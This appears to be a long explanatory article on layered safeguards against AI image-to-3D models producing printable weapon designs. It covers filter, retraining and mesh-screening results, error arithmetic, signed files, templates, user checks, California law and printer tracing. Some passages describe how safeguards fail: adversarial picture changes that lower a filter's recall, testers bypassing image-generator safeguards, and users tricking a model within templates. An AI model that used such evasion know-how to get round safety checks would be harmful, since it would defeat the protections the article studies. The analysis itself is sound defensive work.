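Users can't switch off an AI service's check, but the service can only screen the people who use it. Liu and colleagues tested open-source image-to-3D models as well as commercial ones, and anyone who runs an open-source model on their own computer controls it as fully as a hobbyist controls a printer. An AI service also still has to tell a weapon part from an ordinary one and recognise altered copies.

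### Whether friction is enough

Supporters can concede most of this and still think screening is worthwhile. Veilleux-Lepage says that none of his proposed measures is a panacea, but that together they would "significantly raise the barriers" to making a gun at home. 3D printing lowered those barriers, and checks could partly restore them. 3D Printing Industry's *3D Printer Gun Screening Laws Tested by Technical and Enforcement Doubts* presents the argument that even imperfect obstacles may deter opportunistic misuse.

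Friction might stop someone like the person Liu and colleagues had in mind when they designed their study. That person has no professional design skills, depends on the AI model for the shape, and repairs and prints it with only ordinary tools. If the service refused, they couldn't easily draw the part themselves.

EFF answers that experts would develop the workarounds and publish them, and then anyone able to print a gun today could follow the instructions. This is a serious objection to a check inside printers, where a published workaround could keep working for as long as the printers do. It is less serious for an AI service, because the company can update its check for everyone at once when it learns of a workaround.

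The disagreement comes down to three quantities. Let *c* be the share of would-be makers who are casual, *s* the share of those whom the check stops, and *r* the share of those stopped who then get a weapon some other way. If every determined maker gets through, the check prevents this share of cases:

c × s × (1 − r)

If 60% of would-be makers are casual, the check stops half of them, and half of those stopped find another route, then the check prevents 15% of cases. If 90% of those stopped find another route, it prevents only 3%. Critics in effect expect the check to stop few casual makers and most of those stopped to find another route, while supporters of friction expect the reverse. Neither side has measured any of these three percentages.

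The available evidence comes from other kinds of barriers. Some drone makers install software to keep their drones out of restricted areas such as airports. Veilleux-Lepage says only that such measures have had "mixed results".

California's experience with home-assembled guns is more informative. Police there recovered three untraceable "ghost guns" in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021. In 2022 the state applied the sales rules for complete firearms to finished and unfinished frames and receivers, which people had been buying in kits without a background check. Recoveries fell by 23% between 2021 and 2023. This fits the idea that making weapons harder to obtain reduces their number, but the whole decline can't be attributed to the state law, because recoveries peaked in late 2021 or early 2022 and federal regulators also tightened their rules on kits in 2022.

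Some people may also have switched from kits to printers. The legislator who introduced AB 2047 cites an Everytown report of a 1,000% rise in recoveries of 3D-printed guns between 2020 and 2024. That switch could explain part of the rise, but so could cheaper and better printers.

Direct evidence on print blocking will take years. According to 3DPrint.com's *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, New York's law, signed on May 27, 2026, requires police to report recoveries of 3D-printed firearms to the state. That should give researchers a baseline, but Lieb reports that printers won't have to include blocking technology until 2029, or later if the state's study group decides that it isn't yet feasible.

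## The case for several filters in sequence

A company that runs an image-to-3D service can stop a dangerous design at several points. It can check the photograph when the customer uploads it, train the model not to build certain shapes, and check the finished mesh before the customer downloads it. In a May 2026 study, Liu and colleagues tested a safeguard at each of these points and then combined all three. The study is the most direct evidence on layered screening of AI-made designs, and it also shows what the models produce without safeguards.

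### What the models produce without safeguards

The team started with 114 pictures of objects, which it calls seeds. Some show weapons that injure through their shape alone, such as knuckle dusters. Others show parts and tools that are dangerous because of what they fit, including firearm parts, restricted keys and covers for card skimmers. The rest show real guns and toy or science-fiction models, because people can use a realistic replica to threaten others. The team left out anything whose danger lies in chemistry, electronics or a hidden mechanism, so the results apply only to objects whose danger is visible from outside.

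The researchers made 943 altered pictures from the seeds: 456 from other viewpoints, 405 of poorer quality and 82 with a changed surface that made the object look harmless. The study's total of 1,057 pictures includes the seeds.

The study tested six models, four open-source and two commercial. Two vision-language models (AI systems that can answer questions about pictures) scored each output from 1 to 5 for how well it kept the visible features that make the object dangerous. A score of 3 means the overall shape is right but the finer working surfaces are smoothed over, and a score of 4 or 5 means the dangerous features are clear. The table gives the results for the unaltered seeds.

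| Model | Availability | Average of the two scorers | Higher of the two scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trellis-1 | Open-source | 2.86 | 3.12 |
| Hunyuan3D-2 | Open-source | 3.02 | 3.30 |
| TripoSG | Open-source | 3.13 | 3.40 |
| Hunyuan3D-3 | Commercial | 3.19 | 3.54 |
| Trellis-2 | Open-source | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| VAST-3D | Commercial | 3.36 | 3.66 |

The study's headline range, 3.12 to 3.66, comes from the last column, which uses the higher of the two scores for each object. This is reasonable if the main concern is missing a danger, but the averages better represent a typical output. Firearms and impact weapons scored highest, near 4. Keys and skimmer parts scored somewhat lower because they need very fine detail. In a paired comparison of 80 objects, the team found no statistically significant difference between VAST-3D and Trellis-2, so the best open-source model may be about as capable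 as the best commercial one.

Because software did the scoring, the team compared its scores with people's. Five people rated each of 240 outputs from Trellis-1 and VAST-3D. The researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when two scorers put the objects in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. For dangerous features, one software scorer reached 0.57 and 0.59 on the two models, and the other reached 0.41 and 0.49. This moderate agreement is enough to compare models, but individual scores are less reliable.

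In another check, the team damaged the features that made the objects dangerous in twelve high-scoring meshes. The average score fell from 4.68 to 4.37 after mild damage and to 3.19 after severe damage. Ordinary outputs from Hunyuan3D-3 also average 3.19, so a score near 3 is good evidence that an object is recognisable but weak evidence that it is usable. The scorers also received each object's name, which may have made them more likely to rate a vague shape as dangerous.

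Low-quality pictures gave little protection. For all six models, scores were statistically indistinguishable between mildly and moderately degraded pictures. Making an object look harmless lowered the scores of the commercial models and Trellis-2, but only slightly. The models have learned from their training data what such objects usually look like, so they can fill in much of what a picture leaves out.

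The commercial services flagged three of the 1,057 requests (0.28%). All three went to VAST-3D with poorer-quality pictures of objects that had raised no flag in clean pictures, so the flags look more like accidents than deliberate screening. Some of the pictures showed toy guns and didn't deserve a flag, but three flags would still be only 0.4% of the 759 pictures that the team later classed as dangerous. The researchers reported their findings to the companies behind both services in January 2026, so the checks may have changed since.

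The team also printed ten of the highest-scoring outputs on a consumer printer. Some kept dangerous properties as physical objects, but ten hand-picked prints can't show how often that happens.

### Filters on the photograph

The first safeguard checks the photograph before the model builds anything. The team tested four existing image filters on 2,135 pictures, of which 759 were dangerous and 1,376 were harmless. The harmless pictures included objects that a filter could easily mistake for dangerous ones, such as toy guns and decorative necklaces.

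Liu and colleagues summarise each filter with an F1 score. It combines recall with precision, the share of blocked pictures that really are dangerous:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect filter and close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0.

| Filter | Recall | F1 | False alarms on hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 27.3% | 0.365 | 20.1% |
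| SD Filter | 3.9% | 0.063 | 6.7% |
| MultiHeaded | 1.3% | 0.026 | 5.9% |
| NSFW Detector | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| SigLIP2, after extra training | 87.0% | 0.887 | 7.4% |

The first four filters failed badly. The NSFW Detector caught none of the dangerous pictures, yet its overall accuracy was 64%, because nearly two-thirds of the pictures were harmless and it let them all through.

These filters did poorly largely because their developers designed them for other dangers. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a comparison of image safety filters, explains that the SD Filter compares each picture with 20 sensitive concepts such as "nude" and "sex". A clean photograph of a restricted key resembles none of them. The developers of MultiHeaded trained it on only 800 labelled images, all from AI image generators. The low recall is therefore evidence against using these filters for weapons, but it doesn't show that photographs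 contain too little information for screening.

The last row of the table supports this. Liu and colleagues further trained SigLIP2, a general-purpose image model, on dangerous pictures, hard negatives and everyday photographs. Training gave little weight to easy harmless examples, so the filter learned mostly from the confusing ones. Recall rose to 87%. Together with the F1 score, that implies a precision of about 90%, so roughly one blocked picture in ten was harmless. Precision would be much lower in a real service, because dangerous pictures would be far rarer than the 36% in this collection.

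The trained filter was less reliable against deliberate deception. The team tested it with standard attacks, which make small changes to a picture to mislead a classifier. The filter's success rate on firearm parts, keys and similar components fell from about 0.9 to about 0.7, while its results for impact weapons changed much less. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that impact weapons can be identified by their coarse shape, which small changes to the picture leave intact. Identifying keys and firearm parts depends more on fine visual detail.

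### Retraining the generator

The second safeguard changes the generator so that a picture of a dangerous object produces a plain cube. The team collected 200 dangerous meshes made by two of the models, rendered each from 24 directions, and paired all 4,800 pictures with a cube. It also used 6,000 pictures of 250 harmless objects, paired with their correct shapes, so that the model would keep its ordinary abilities.

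The researchers used a method called LoRA, which leaves the model's original numbers alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's large tables of numbers, the retrained model uses

W + BA

where *B* and *A* are two much narrower tables. For example, a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries. If *B* has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, training adjusts only 16,000. This makes retraining cheaper and is meant to limit the damage to everything else the model has learned.

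Retraining made Hunyuan3D-2 much safer within the first 2,500 steps, but the quality of its harmless objects collapsed. Between 5,000 and 15,000 steps, that quality gradually recovered while most of the safety gain remained. The team trained the model on computer renderings and tested it on real photographs, so it had learned more than a fixed list of pictures. Throughout training, however, pictures that disguised a dangerous object got through more often than ordinary ones.

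Retraining failed on Trellis-1 and Trellis-2 because of the way these models build an object. *Structured 3D Latents for Scalable and Versatile 3D Generation* (Xiang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) describes the original Trellis as two networks that run in sequence. The first chooses which cells, called voxels, the object's surface passes through in a 64 × 64 × 64 grid, on average about 20,000 of 262,144. The second adds finer shape and appearance to those cells. If the first network lays out an L-shaped shelf bracket, the second can make it look like wood or steel, but it can't turn the bracket into a cube.

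Xiang and colleagues present this separation as an advantage because users can vary an object's details without changing its overall shape. The separation also means that safety training has no useful effect on the second network. When Liu and colleagues retrained only that network, the models did not learn to return cubes. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), which studied Trellis for a different purpose, also found that changing the second network mainly alters texture and barely affects geometry.

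Retraining the first network caused the opposite problem, breaking harmless objects into fragments even when the training was moderate. Every object depends on the grid that this network produces, so an error in the grid can ruin a bracket as easily as a weapon, and the second network can't repair it. The team found no setting that made the voxel-based models safer while keeping them useful.

Later work suggests a different method might succeed. In *STAGE*, Dziekan, Spurek and Malarz (2026) edited a version of Trellis that works from text, removing 15 everyday concepts, including cubes, wood and cats, one at a time. They calculated a correction to the way the model reads a prompt, without retraining it, so that it treats "cat", for example, as "chair". Apart from a small shift that applies to every prompt, the correction depends only on the features of a prompt that distinguish cats from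 chairs, so most unrelated prompts change little.

Dziekan and colleagues scored each edit from 0 to 100, with high marks only for edits that removed the target and preserved everything else.

| Network edited | Score for shapes | Score for objects |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 77.7 | 66.7 |
| Second only | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Both | 77.2 | 67.7 |

The second row confirms that editing the second network alone can't remove a shape. The first row shows that an edit to the first network can remove one without wrecking the model, something Liu and colleagues did not manage. Editing both networks to remove an object still had side effects, with the model's preservation of other objects averaging 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

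It is unclear how much this would help with weapons. A safety edit might have to remove pistols but keep toy pistols, which are harder to tell apart than cats and chairs. The method also corrects how the model processes text, so it would need to be adapted for customers who upload only a photograph.

### Filters on the finished shape

The third safeguard checks the mesh. The team trained and tested six detectors on 1,500 objects: 500 AI-generated ones that had scored above 4 for dangerous features, 200 hard negatives and 800 ordinary objects.

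The detectors differ in how they describe a shape. One uses simple measurements such as volume and surface area. Two are neural networks: PointNet, which Columbia University also tested, and MeshCNN, which works on the edges of the mesh's triangles. Two more reuse the encoders of Hunyuan3D-2 and TripoSG.

The sixth, called D2, dates from 2002. It picks 1,024 random points on the surface, measures the distance between every pair and counts how many of the roughly 524,000 distances fall into each of 64 ranges. Turning the object doesn't change the counts, but changing its shape usually does. On a sphere, distances become more common as they get longer, up to the diameter. On a thin rod, short distances are the most common and very long ones are rare, because only points near opposite ends are that far apart.

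The better detectors had F1 scores of about 0.7 to 0.8. The detector with the TripoSG encoder did best overall, with an accuracy above 85%, but it wrongly blocked 32.7% of the hard negatives, compared with 12.4% for D2.

Liu and colleagues conclude that geometry alone is not enough for reliable filtering when objects look alike. This agrees with the critics who say that shape doesn't show what an object is for. But D2, a simple count of distances, separated look-alikes better than a modern encoder did, so the meshes must contain useful information that the encoder-based detector failed to use. Part of D2's advantage could come from flagging fewer objects of every kind, although its overall accuracy was similar to PointNet's and MeshCNN's.

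All six of Liu and colleagues' detectors did much worse than Columbia University's, which had the easier task of finding altered copies of 28 known devices among unrelated objects. The six had to learn broad classes of dangerous objects and distinguish them from look-alikes chosen to cause confusion.

### The three safeguards together

For the combined test, the team ran the trained picture filter first, then the retrained generator, then the shape filter with the TripoSG encoder. A dangerous design counted as retained only if it got past every stage. The test included ordinary pictures of dangerous objects, disguised ones and pictures altered to attack the filter.

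| Safeguards in use | Dangerous geometry retained | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Picture filter | About 30% | About 4% |
| Picture filter and retraining | Under 5% | About 11% |
| Picture filter, retraining and shape filter | Under 1% | About 11% |
| Picture filter and shape filter, no retraining | About 6% | Not stated |

The results with retraining are for Hunyuan3D-2, because the team skipped that stage on Trellis-2. The study's text doesn't state whether the 6% is for Trellis-2 or for Hunyuan3D-2 without retraining. The "under 1%" result doesn't necessarily apply to image-to-3D models in general, because the team achieved it only on a model it could retrain successfully.

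The picture filter let through about 30% of the dangerous requests in the combined test, compared with 13% in its own test, probably because the combined test contained more pictures meant to deceive it. Retraining then removed at least five-sixths of what was left. Without retraining, the shape filter received the full 30% and stopped about four-fifths of it.

Retraining added most of the false alarms, raising the total from about 4% to about 11%. The shape filter apparently added few more, which is surprising because it wrongly blocked a third of the hard negatives in its own test. The earlier stages may already have stopped many of the harmless objects it would have wrongly blocked.

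Liu and colleagues recommend choosing layers to suit the model instead of always using all of them. Where retraining works, they would make the final shape filter optional, because retraining removes most of the remaining danger and another filter could cause more false alarms. If the model can't be retrained, they would use a shape filter that focuses on the most dangerous structures.

Even the best combination would be hard to run as a public service. With a million harmless requests a year and a false-alarm rate of 11%, it would reject 110,000 of them. Columbia University's target would allow only 100 such rejections.

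### How errors combine

Doctors face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms when they use two tests for one disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes two rules for combining the results. Under the "OR" rule, a patient counts as positive if either test is positive, and under the "AND" rule, only if both are. A screening service can likewise block a design when any check flags it, or only when more than one does.

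Suppose a service has three checks with miss rates *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ and false-alarm rates *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃. If their errors are independent and the service blocks on any flag, then

miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × m₃

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)

A design gets through only if all three checks pass it. If each check misses 20% of dangerous designs and falsely blocks 4% of harmless ones, the combined miss rate is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. The combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.115, or 11.5%.

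The service could instead require two flags. A dangerous design then gets through if no check flags it, which has a probability of 0.008, or if exactly one does. Any of the three checks could raise that one flag, so the probability of exactly one flag is 3 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.096. The miss rate is 0.008 + 0.096 = 0.104, or 10.4%.

For a harmless design, the probability of exactly two false alarms is 3 × 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0046. Three false alarms add less than 0.0001, so the false-alarm rate is about 0.5%.

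| Rule for blocking | Missed out of 1,000 dangerous designs | Blocked out of 1,000 harmless designs |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 200 | 40 |
| Any of three flags | 8 | 115 |
| At least two of three flags | 104 | 5 |
| All three flags | 488 | Fewer than 1 |

Compared with using one check, requiring two flags roughly halves the misses and cuts false alarms by almost nine-tenths. Blocking on any flag reduces misses much further but produces nearly three times as many false alarms as one check. Requiring all three flags almost eliminates false alarms, but the service would miss nearly half the dangerous designs.

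*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that researchers often assume tests are independent because it simplifies the mathematics, but real test results may be correlated. If the same designs tend to fool every check, a second check catches fewer of the cases that the first one missed, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, so the real miss rate under the any-flag rule will be higher than 0.8%.

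According to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, when a positive on either of two tests counts as a positive result overall, the combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the separate rates. By the same reasoning, three checks with false-alarm rates of 4% each can block at most 12% of harmless designs, whether or not the checks are independent.

The any-flag figures of 0.8% and 11.5% are close to the results of Liu and colleagues' full pipeline. This match doesn't show that the pipeline's safeguards fail independently, because the rates in this example are invented and the real stages' rates differed from one another.

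Columbia University's targets are a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. By the same formulas, three independent checks under the any-flag rule could each miss 10% of dangerous designs and still meet the first target, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But to meet the second, each could wrongly block only about 1 harmless design in 30,000. If the service required two flags, each check could wrongly block about 1 in 170 harmless designs but could miss no more than about 1.8% of dangerous ones. Layering with the any-flag rule therefore suits checks that miss quite a lot but almost never raise a false alarm. The trained picture filter wrongly blocked about 4% of harmless requests, which is far too many to meet that standard.

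The rules also differ in how much work they require. Under the any-flag rule, a service can stop as soon as the picture filter flags the photograph, without building the shape. A service that requires two flags and has only a picture filter and a shape filter must build the shape even after that first flag. Retraining can't supply the second flag, because it changes what the generator makes and doesn't flag requests.

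The medical review also describes a compromise called "believe the extreme", in which only patients with an unclear first result take the second test. A design service could block objects that their photographs show are almost certainly dangerous, pass those that are almost certainly harmless, and use the shape filter only for the rest. Fewer harmless objects would then go through the shape filter, so it would have fewer chances to block one by mistake. However, a dangerous object that looked clearly harmless in its photograph would never reach the shape filter.

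### What another layer adds in practice

Companies that generate images already use layered screening on a large scale. Their filters detect forbidden images, so the error rates don't carry over to 3D designs, but the results show the drawbacks that adding another layer can have.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator the company added to GPT-4o. Before release, testers tried to bypass the safeguards, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. OpenAI first measured a system that could block prompts and finished pictures, then let the chat model refuse requests as well.

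| Safeguards | Outputs that broke the rules | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking of prompts and finished pictures | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| The same, plus refusals by the chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |

The extra layer cut unsafe outputs by about a third but more than doubled wrongful refusals. That increase may be excessive for blocking pictures that merely break a content rule, but acceptable for blocking files that would let someone print a weapon. The test used conversations from people probing the system's limits, so the rates for ordinary customers may be quite different.

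OpenAI still used this arrangement for ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026. The system can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. A separate safety model then checks the text and pictures that go into the generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. On prompts meant to produce forbidden images, OpenAI reports that two versions showed the user an unsafe picture 1.09% and 1.41% of the time, compared with 1.64% for the previous release. These rates cover only prompts that deserved scrutiny, so they don't measure how often the system refuses harmless ones.

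A company that runs its own image-to-3D generator can use all three safeguards that Liu and colleagues tested, which are picture filters, shape filters and retraining. In a slicer, extra layers would mostly be more shape filters. Someone who runs an open-source generator at home can leave out the picture and shape filters. Only retraining comes with the downloaded model, and it failed on Trellis-2, the open-source model that scored highest for dangerous features. Protection against designs from that model would have to come later, from a check on the finished mesh or from a safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising the design.

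## The case for safeguards that work without recognising the design

Picture filters, shape filters and catalogues all work poorly on dangerous designs that look unlike anything they already cover. Some people therefore favour safeguards that don't depend on a design's appearance. They would check who uses a powerful generator, which files a printer accepts and what the generator can build. They would also control the other parts and materials a weapon needs, and make printed objects traceable. Retraining a generator to return a cube in place of a dangerous object is a different approach, because its developers must first choose which objects it should refuse.

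### Blocking what is listed, or admitting what is approved

Almost all the designs that AI tools produce are ones nobody has listed. A blocklist lets these designs through, while an approved list, which allows only the designs on it, stops them.

Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones in a year. Suppose also that 95% of each kind produce a file that has never existed before, and that both lists cover every older file.

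| Rule | Dangerous designs passed, out of 100 | Harmless designs blocked, out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Block exact copies of listed files | 95 | 0 |
| Admit only exact copies of approved files | 0 | 950,000 |

The blocklist is nearly useless here because a blocklist that compares shapes would catch only those of the 95 designs that resemble a listed one. The approved list would put the service out of business, since such lists suit places that print a few designs over and over. For example, an approved list would barely affect a repair workshop that makes the same 40 spare parts every month.

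The service could ask staff to approve each new file. At five minutes per file, the 950,000 harmless ones would take about 79,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 people. Staff would also have to judge whether unfamiliar shapes are dangerous, so the safeguard would still depend on recognising the design. The service therefore has to approve something that stays the same between requests, such as the template from which it builds a design or the person who asks for it.

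### Signed files

Where an approved list does make sense, a printer needs a way to tell whether a file is on it. A digital signature lets the printer check this without an internet connection. The approver keeps a secret number, the private key, and the printer stores a matching public key. The approver combines the private key with the file's fingerprint (a short string computed by a hash function) to produce a signature, and the printer uses the public key to check that signature.

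A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows the arithmetic. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, the private key 7, and the file's fingerprint 4. The approver computes

4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33

and attaches 16 to the file as its signature. The printer then computes

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33

The result equals the fingerprint, so the printer accepts the job. If someone alters the file and its fingerprint becomes 5, the calculation still gives 4, so the printer rejects the job. Anyone could work out this private key from the factors of 33, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

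Any change to a file changes its exact fingerprint. This sensitivity makes fingerprints useless as a blocklist but helps the screener here, since an altered file loses its approval. It also inconveniences honest users. Someone who widens a screw hole in an approved shelf bracket by half a millimetre needs a new signature. The slicer adds another complication because it turns the approved mesh into G-code, which the original signature doesn't cover. Either the printer must receive the mesh itself, or the slicer must check the first signature and add its own.

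Phones and game consoles already use signatures to ensure that they run only approved software. For consumer 3D printers, the nearest equivalent is in AB 2047, the California bill on print blocking. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Firearms* (2026), one design under the bill would make a printer accept G-code only from a single slicer, and another would use "handshake authentication". Both could prove that a job came through authorised software, but that software would still run a detector, so the proof would show only that a check took place. Critics of print blocking also point out that an owner who replaces the printer's built-in software could remove the signature check.

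### Templates with bounded settings

A template is a design program with a few named dimensions that the user may change within limits. A bracket template might allow plates from 40 to 300 mm long, a thickness from 3 to 10 mm and screw holes from 3 to 8 mm wide. The user describes the part in an ordinary sentence. A language model picks the template and fills in the values, a separate program rejects any value outside the limits, and the template builds the shape. Because the model can't write its own geometry, a user who tricks the model can still only get a shape that the templates allow.

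Approving one template covers every design it can produce. A bracket template with five settings and 100 possible values for each can produce 100⁵, or ten billion, different brackets, and every one may be a file that nobody has made before.

The approver can't inspect ten billion brackets and has to reason about the whole range. Setting each dimension to its smallest or largest value gives 2⁵ = 32 extreme versions to check first, but the sizes in between matter too. Some objects are dangerous because they fit something else, and a part that fits at 6 mm may be harmless at both 3 mm and 8 mm. Narrow limits make the job easier, but it becomes impossible if the template has open-ended options, such as letting the customer upload any outline to cut into the plate.

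Templates don't fully solve the problem that a shape doesn't reveal its purpose. Customers can use a template for plain tubes whatever they want the tubes for. However, the person approving the template considers the problem once, with time to consult an expert, and can restrict the lengths and diameters on offer or reserve the template for verified customers.

Templates don't serve people who want an object that no template covers. A handful of dimensions can easily describe a bracket, a knob or a storage box, but not a figurine of somebody's dog. Image-to-3D models are built to copy arbitrary objects, so confining one to templates would remove most of its value. Templates suit the code route much better. File-sharing sites have long offered designs with a few adjustable dimensions, but they do so for convenience, and nobody appears to have published a trial of templates as a safeguard against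 weapons.

### Checking the user

A service that wants to keep free-form design can restrict who can use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes how its members and others handle access to models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer writes a policy on acceptable uses, reviews an applicant's intended use, verifies their identity and trustworthiness, and then grants a level of access. For example, verified medical researchers might get a version that discusses pathogens more freely so they can work on vaccines.

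A design service could copy this arrangement by letting anyone use the templates but only verified customers ask for arbitrary mechanical parts. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends measures against people who open several accounts, and suggests that users with special access follow good security practices, since anyone who took over a trusted account would get its weaker safeguards. Developers can watch for warning signs such as a login from an unexpected country. They can also release a new model in stages, first to a small group under strict monitoring, then to verified businesses, then to researchers and finally to the public.

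The service in the earlier example receives a million harmless requests a year. If templates cover 60% of them, and nine in ten of the remaining customers agree to verify themselves, the service would turn away 4% of harmless requests, or 40,000 a year. That is well below the measured 11% that the full set of filters blocked in Liu and colleagues' study, although the percentages in this example are invented.

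The number of dangerous requests that would get through is harder to estimate. Verification shows who someone is, but that is only weak evidence of what they plan to do. It should discourage people who rely on anonymity, and it gives investigators a name afterwards. It won't stop a customer with a clean record and a plausible story, so its value depends on how many would-be makers are willing to identify themselves.

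### California's limits on gun-making machines

California restricts machines and their users instead of designs. Section 29185 of the California Penal Code allows only state-licensed manufacturers to make a firearm with a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine, which carves a part from a solid block. It also bars everyone else from buying or possessing a machine whose "sole or primary function" is manufacturing firearms, and bars sellers from supplying them with one. Violations are misdemeanours, and the armed forces, police and forensic laboratories are exempt. The law has covered milling machines since 2022 and printers since 2024, and it gave existing owners 90 days to sell their machines to an eligible buyer, surrender them or take them out of the state.

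The phrase "sole or primary function" has led to litigation. Defense Distributed, the group that published the first printable pistol, sold a milling machine called the Ghost Gunner and sued California over the law in 2022. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Ghost Gunner or Coast Runner?* (2024) that the company acknowledged in court filings that people used the machine to make unserialised gun parts. California later brought its own suit, alleging that the company had rebranded the machine as the Coast Runner to get round the law. According to Courthouse News, a lawyer for Coast Runner replied that these are "general machines" that can also make things like screws. GIFFORDS, a gun-violence prevention group, reports in *California v. Coast Runner* that a court order bars marketing or selling the machine in California until the case ends. GIFFORDS isn't neutral, since its lawyers help represent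 the state, but the order is on the public record.

The dispute resembles the one about shapes, because examining a milling machine doesn't show what it is for, any more than examining a spring does. A court, however, can consider evidence that isn't in a mesh, such as a seller's advertising. Section 3273.62 of the California Civil Code presumes a violation if a seller aims its marketing at people who want to make guns and fails to verify that the buyer may lawfully do so. The seller can try to rebut that presumption.

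A newer law has required identity checks since January 2026. The California Department of Justice explains in *New Laws Related to Ghost Guns* (2025) that sellers of a "firearm manufacturing machine" must warn the buyer about the law, obtain an acknowledgement, and see proof that the buyer is at least 18. The delivery address must match the buyer's identification, and the courier must check the identification again and collect a signature. The definition covers machines marketed, or reasonably designed or intended, for making guns, gun components or certain accessories.

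An ordinary printer sold for making figurines appears to fall outside this definition. Most hobbyists therefore face no identity check, but the check also doesn't stop anyone from making a gun on an ordinary printer. Only the ban on unlicensed manufacture applies to those guns, and it works through punishment. In its case for AB 2047, Everytown lists arrests between September 2025 and February 2026, including that of a San Jose teenager who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. These arrests show that the ban doesn't stop everyone, but not how many people it deterred.

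### Components and materials

A printed frame is only part of a gun. A state can regulate the parts the maker still has to buy, and this works equally well whether the frame's design came from an AI model, a file-sharing site or a skilled engineer.

California has applied this to barrels since January 2026. According to the California Department of Justice, anyone who buys an unattached barrel must generally collect it in person from a licensed dealer, must be at least 18 and must not be legally barred from owning a gun. Online shops must ship the barrel to such a dealer. From July 2027, most buyers will also have to pass an eligibility check, and the dealer will send the state a record of the sale. The legal definition includes unfinished barrels that someone could readily complete, which closes a loophole that sellers of unfinished frames once used. Canada has similarly required buyers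 to hold a firearms licence for essential parts such as barrels and handgun slides since September 2024, Veilleux-Lepage notes.

Component control places almost no burden on people who print harmless objects such as brackets, but lawful gun owners must visit a dealer for a replacement barrel. It covers only weapons that need a controlled part. A knuckle duster or a copied key doesn't need one, and a conversion device needs a handgun, which its maker may already own. The Californian and Canadian rules are also too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on printed guns.

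Controls on raw materials make more sense for industrial printers than for household ones. The plastic in a printed gun part may come from the same spool as a figurine, so restricting it would affect everyone who prints at home, whereas specialised metal powders have fewer buyers. Siluianov (2024), in *Printers of Mass Destruction*, an opinion piece on nuclear proliferation, argues for tighter export controls on design files, these powders and the advanced machines that use them. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen (2026), in *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, explain that international export regimes already cover some high-end machines, materials and technical data, but unevenly.

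Some researchers consider digital files and know-how particularly hard to control because people can share them so easily. Siluianov describes a 2023 case in which the American company 3D Systems faced a $27 million penalty for emailing sensitive drawings of military electronics to a subsidiary in China. An email doesn't pass through customs, where an officer might find a physical shipment such as a drum of metal powder.

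### Tracing an object to its printer

Tracing can't block the first print, but it may deter someone who expects the police to link a recovered weapon to a particular printer. Police can make that link using the printer's records, accidental traces on the weapon or a deliberate mark.

The simplest of these safeguards is a record of what a printer has done. *Investigating 3D Printer Residual Data* (Miller, Gatlin and colleagues, 2019) compared copies of a printer's stored data from before and after use. The differences revealed the printed designs, the print history and which menus the user had opened. Such records can link a suspect's printer to a design, but investigators have to find the printer first.

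Printers leave accidental traces because no motor, belt or nozzle is perfect. On one surface that Li, Rathore and colleagues examined in *PrinTracker* (2018), the design specified plastic lines 0.40 mm wide, but the actual widths included 0.34, 0.42 and 1.11 mm. A printer tends to repeat the same pattern of errors on everything it prints. The team scanned printed keys on an ordinary flatbed scanner, reduced the texture to 20 numbers and trained a program to identify which of 14 printers had made a key.

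The program had an average precision of 91.81% and a recall of 92.59% when it used the banding on flat areas. It made no mistakes when it used the texture near the edges, where the nozzle changes direction sharply. Its scores stayed above 99% when the team varied the printing speed, layer thickness and material within a modest range, and it needed only about 2 mm² of edge texture. It did worse on curved objects, which is a real limitation because many gun parts are curved. Precision and recall were around 83% for two cylindrical shapes, because a flatbed scanner can't focus on a strongly curved surface.

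The team also reported 99.79% precision and recall in telling printers that melt plastic from those that harden liquid resin. Knowing the printer type would narrow a search slightly but could not identify an individual machine.

Later work identified printers from other traces. The University at Buffalo's *Study* (2021) describes ThermoTag, which identifies a printer with 92% accuracy from characteristics of its hot end, the part that melts the plastic. The University of Illinois's *3D printers leave hidden ‘fingerprints’ that reveal part origins* reports 98% accuracy from one square millimetre of surface, using a program trained on phone-camera photographs of 9,192 parts made on 21 machines.

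For comparison, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports tests of 173 examiners on bullets and cartridge cases from conventional guns.

| Evidence | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets, human examiners | 0.656% | 2.87% |
| Cartridge cases, human examiners | 0.933% | 1.87% |
| Printed surface, flat-area texture | 7.6% | 7.6% |
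| Printed surface, edge texture | 0% in the test | 0% in the test |

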